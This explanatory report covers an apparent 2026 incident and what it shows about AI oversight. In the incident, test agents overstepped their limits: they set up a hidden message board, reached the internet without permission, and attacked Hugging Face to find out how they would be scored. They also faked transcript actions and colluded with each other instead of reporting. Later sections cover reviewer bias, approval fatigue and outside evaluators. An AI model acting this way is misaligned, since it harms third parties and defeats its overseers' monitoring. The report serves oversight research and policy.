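The incident arose from ExploitGym, a test in which a model must break into a program by exploiting one specified weakness. Each agent was supposed to work in isolation from the others. Some of the tasks appear to be impossible, since no model has ever solved 198 of the 898. Agents stuck on these looked for ways to cheat and found that they could leave each other notes in an internal service that supplied their software.

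METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents used this improvised message board between 8 and 13 July to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, mainly to learn how the test would score them.

Agents had been using similar message boards since May. OpenAI's report describes four occasions when staff noticed that something was wrong:

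| Date in 2026 | What staff noticed | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | A team saw an agent using a message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | The report describes no response |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool flagged odd network activity, which responders traced to ExploitGym agents using a message board | On-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop |
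| 5 July | The software service had crashed, and responders found that agents had taken control of it | They took it offline and rebuilt it, and cyber tests resumed on 7 July |
| 19 July | A monitoring tool flagged unusual use of internal accounts | They stopped the tests and on 20 July found the link to Hugging Face |

The responders had learned about the message board on 27 June, but the leaders in charge of detecting and responding to incidents still didn't know about it, or how much it mattered, when OpenAI repaired the damage of early July. As at the SEC, one part of the organization had information another part needed. OpenAI fixed the flaws it knew about and restarted the tests, and agents reached the internet again just after midnight on 8 July. The report omits who approved the restart and whether it needed more than one person's consent.

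The slow response may also have changed the model. OpenAI trained the research prototype during the weeks when agents had a message board and improper internet access, and later found that training had reinforced the use of such channels. Ignoring an alarm during training lets the run continue, and may also teach the model to repeat the behavior that triggered the alarm.

On 16 July, Hugging Face announced a security incident. The next day, OpenAI, a customer, asked whether the incident had affected its data. Three days later, OpenAI realized that its own agents were probably responsible. The agents gained this extra time without having to deceive any of the staff, as in AISI's test later that month.

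OpenAI has since introduced a rule that the safety, security and research staff who receive a serious alert should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. This puts the burden of proof on the people who want to continue, as the missile crews' rules do. If staff had treated the 27 June alert as serious under this rule, they would probably have stopped the test, because their investigation had confirmed the activity. The rule still depends on somebody answering the alert, and when OpenAI published the report, it was still building a system that would end a test automatically if nobody did.

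### What the logs held and who read them

OpenAI kept detailed transcripts that included the agents' reasoning, and it ran the system that hosted the message board. An auditor could have read the agents' plans while they were still discussing them.

OpenAI already monitored its models' reasoning automatically, but it had concentrated on models that staff used for coding, and much less on research and testing. The company copied the message board on 20 July, a week after the attack on Hugging Face ended, so the log could help people explain the incident but not prevent it. The first outside readers, two METR employees and a contractor from the AI safety organization Redwood Research, arrived on 29 July.

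The company estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face, but it made that estimate when it already understood the incident. The agents also wrote openly about what they were doing. METR found that they seemed uninterested in disguising their reasoning, even while some worked hard to falsify other parts of their transcripts. A model that expected someone to read its reasoning might be more careful about what it wrote.

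The record also had gaps. METR estimates that its transcripts covered a little over 90% of the activity on the message board, and some agents also shared files through outside services. By 19 July, agents had taken control of the system that held the board, so they could in principle have edited the board before OpenAI copied it, though METR thinks this is unlikely.

In at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of those METR examined, an agent had faked an action. The transcript showed one command, but the agent had arranged for something else to happen. Every case METR found was a small and obvious experiment, and setting up the trick left visible traces. OpenAI states that none of the manipulation attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. Both accounts could be true, since a log can accurately record a false output. But an auditor would still need a separate record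 that the model can't access.

The agents were mostly trying to fool a check that, according to METR, OpenAI had not implemented. Within hours of setting up the message board, they had worked out how to produce the answers to all their tasks. They didn't simply submit them, because they believed the scoring system would check their transcripts and reject answers obtained by cheating.

This supports the view that uncertainty about an institution makes it harder to deceive. The agents gave up an easy success because they overestimated the oversight. But uncertainty also led them to spend days investigating the scoring system, and eventually to attack another company for information about it. An institution that relies on hidden checks should therefore consider what an AI might do to discover them.

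### Models that review models

Reading 70,000 messages at 30 seconds each would take one person about 73 working days. The transcripts were much longer, many of them millions of tokens (the word fragments that language models process). METR's team had six days on OpenAI's premises, so it handed most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents used roughly $400,000 of computing credit, which OpenAI provided free.

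GPT-5.6 Sol had itself taken part in the incident, making up about 5% of the agents. METR found that the reviewing agents made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time, and often adopted the point of view of the agent they were reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code, under an innocent-sounding description. The reviewing agent didn't clearly explain that this was deceptive. A second reviewer suggested that the first may have overstated the problem, partly because other agents on the message board had approved the change.

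METR saw no evidence that the AI reviewers were lying, but it couldn't rule this out. A model from a different developer might have been less sympathetic, though OpenAI would presumably have been reluctant to let a competitor's model read its transcripts. METR could not have done a similar investigation in the time available without AI reviewers. They could read almost all of the material, though unreliably, while a careful reading would have covered very little of it.

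The agents' conduct also suggests that one copy of a model may not report another. METR counted 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack began, and over 90% of them joined the attack. They recognized that it was unethical and outside their assigned task, but joined to help their peers. Some recruited other agents and pressed them to sacrifice their own chance of passing the test for the group's benefit.

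At OpenAI, automated systems now do much of the initial review. The company aims to monitor the reasoning of every model that has access to tools, and to notify staff within 30 minutes when a monitor finds something worrying. In its coding product's auto-review mode, a second model checks any action that needs extra permissions and can block it or ask the user to confirm it. In OpenAI's preliminary experiments, auto-review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each record tested from the incident.

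OpenAI's report gives no figure for the share of review that models do, but the company's staff could not have read the millions of records it searched after the incident. The people still involved increasingly see only what a model has selected. Three approvers who receive the same model's selection therefore rely on a single source.

### The person who clicks "approve"

Many companies that use AI agents leave approval to whoever is working with the agent. The agent stops before a risky step and asks the user for permission. Mitchell and colleagues point out that this gives the user two roles, since she wants the task finished and must also judge whether each step is safe. Separation of duties is supposed to keep one person from holding both roles.

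Mitchell and colleagues argue that repeated requests cause approval fatigue, in which users stop paying close attention to what they approve. Long use of AI may also weaken the skills a good overseer needs. They connect this with what Bainbridge, in 1983, called an irony of automation. The more a system does by itself, the less practice its operator gets, so the operator is badly prepared when something goes wrong. Even experienced programmers take shortcuts with coding agents, such as assuming an agent will do what its plan describes.

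In this way, they argue, agents push people out of the loop while the people formally remain in it. This can happen to a user who works alone, so it doesn't depend on social shirking, and the company doesn't have to replace anybody. Developers often train models on people's responses, so careless approvals might also teach a model that its bad requests were good ones.

Theirs is a position paper, and some of its evidence about agents comes from users' own accounts. It gives good reasons to expect approvers to become less careful but doesn't establish how quickly this happens. Its proposed remedies, such as pauses that make users think, rotation between tasks and training to recognize fatigue, seem sensible but also need testing.

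A company can't tell from the approval rate alone whether a user reads the requests she approves. Suppose an agent makes 200 requests a day and one request in a thousand is bad. A perfectly careful user would approve 99.9% of them, while a user who approved everything without reading would approve 100% and let through about one bad request each working week. The company could tell the two users apart much faster by planting false requests than by waiting for a disaster.

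Telling people to read more carefully doesn't solve the problem either. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), Faas, Kerstan and colleagues ran four workshops in which computer scientists and psychologists checked an AI's grading of student tests. Each participant had 20 minutes to check 82 answers, or less than 15 seconds per answer. Participants often tried to check every test, which they found ineffective and frustrating. They had a better experience when they worked out the AI's strengths and weaknesses and used these to look for mistakes.

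Concentrating on likely problems makes sense for catching honest errors, but a deceptive AI could avoid the places where its overseers usually look. The company could have approvers check a few requests at random as well.

Overseers may also come under attack. Ditz, Lazar and colleagues (2025), some of whom work at Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, argue in *Secure Human Oversight of AI* that human oversight creates a new target, which debates about whether overseers are effective have mostly ignored. When a law requires competent overseers, attackers also learn whom to bribe, threaten or mislead. Companies should therefore protect their approvers as they protect passwords, although they can't isolate approvers, who have to keep talking to people.

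### Evaluators inside the company

Outside evaluators can notice things that a company's staff have come to accept, and they don't depend on its managers for promotion. In 2026 they gained more freedom to publish what they found, though they had little to begin with. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve its post.

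For the Hugging Face investigation in August, OpenAI could remove any non-public information from METR's report, but METR could state whether the removed material was important. The agreed scope did not cover how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or whether its response was adequate, and an oversight institution would want independent answers to both questions.

METR took no payment for that work apart from the computing credits, but it said that it relies on good relationships with AI companies and worried that a harsh report might discourage them from inviting investigators in future. It acknowledged that this affected some of its drafting and editing decisions, though it stood by its conclusions. Its candour makes the report more credible, but the admission also shows how an evaluator with good intentions can feel some of the pressures that lead to capture.

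That September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access. The evaluators would check that the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess its models and training. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made the same pledge for his company. Amodei compared the arrangement to the way regulators sometimes place supervisors inside banks.

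Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argued that it was not, because METR has too few staff, is too close to the industry, and has no authority over Anthropic that the company can't withdraw. METR had disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. An accountant with close personal ties to a client might have to withdraw from an audit.

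Anthropic announced the terms a month later, on 15 October. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture. Anthropic can't veto their findings on risks, incidents and its practices. It can require narrowly defined redactions, but METR may publicly question them without revealing the redacted material.

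Other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons part of Anthropic's August risk report and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Reuters reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant control over what evaluators could publish because they feared losing trade secrets, though one of its sources said Anthropic became more open as the negotiations went on.

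These terms meet some of Gyges's objections, since METR can now publish criticism that Anthropic dislikes. They don't meet the objection about authority, because Anthropic chose its evaluator, and METR can warn the public about a model but can't block its release. A bank supervisor, by contrast, can resort to legal powers. METR is more like the software company's auditor than an approver.

Evaluators also depend on employees who are willing to talk to them. The day before Anthropic's announcement, METR had proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff. OpenAI's dismissal of three employees that autumn suggests why such interviews could matter. The company said they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, told CNBC they believed they were dismissed because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators.

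OpenAI disputes their account. Balesni also wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak up. If staff believe that contact with evaluators could get them fired, they will probably report fewer concerns, even if the company had a good reason for the dismissals. In ACFE's data, tips exposed far more frauds than internal audit did, so an evaluator who hears only from official contacts may miss much of what employees know.

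On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR and Apollo Research, for what it calls a first phase. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of partners but argued that the arrangement falls short of Altman's pledge of employee-level access. OpenAI presented the arrangement as fulfilling its commitments under the White House accord and didn't mention the earlier pledge. Mowshowitz hoped the company would use this phase to move toward the access Altman had pledged.

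Even evaluators with full access would struggle to stop a fast attack. At Hugging Face, the agents took less than 13 hours to go from controlling one part of a system to having administrator powers in several places. Six people who study a company's models and publish assessments are better suited to catching slower problems, such as a monitoring programme that covers the wrong models or staff who have stopped questioning an AI's requests.

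### When a developer refuses

Developers can still refuse when they have clear evidence of a problem. On 25 July 2026, five days after it discovered its agents' probable role in the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI stopped all training and use of the research prototype and the models derived from it. The decision was relatively easy because the company had never planned to sell the prototype and another company had already suffered harm.

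In September, Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorized scope. Like the fictional company in *AI 2027*, OpenAI had competitors, but it held the model back before a public release could harm anyone.

This is good evidence that a developer's internal tests can change a commercially important decision. It is weaker evidence of what the company would do at other times, because the Hugging Face incident was recent and politicians and the press were watching. The model had also overstepped its limits where testers could see it. If it had recognized the tests and behaved well until release, as some researchers worry newer models might, OpenAI would have had much less reason to refuse.
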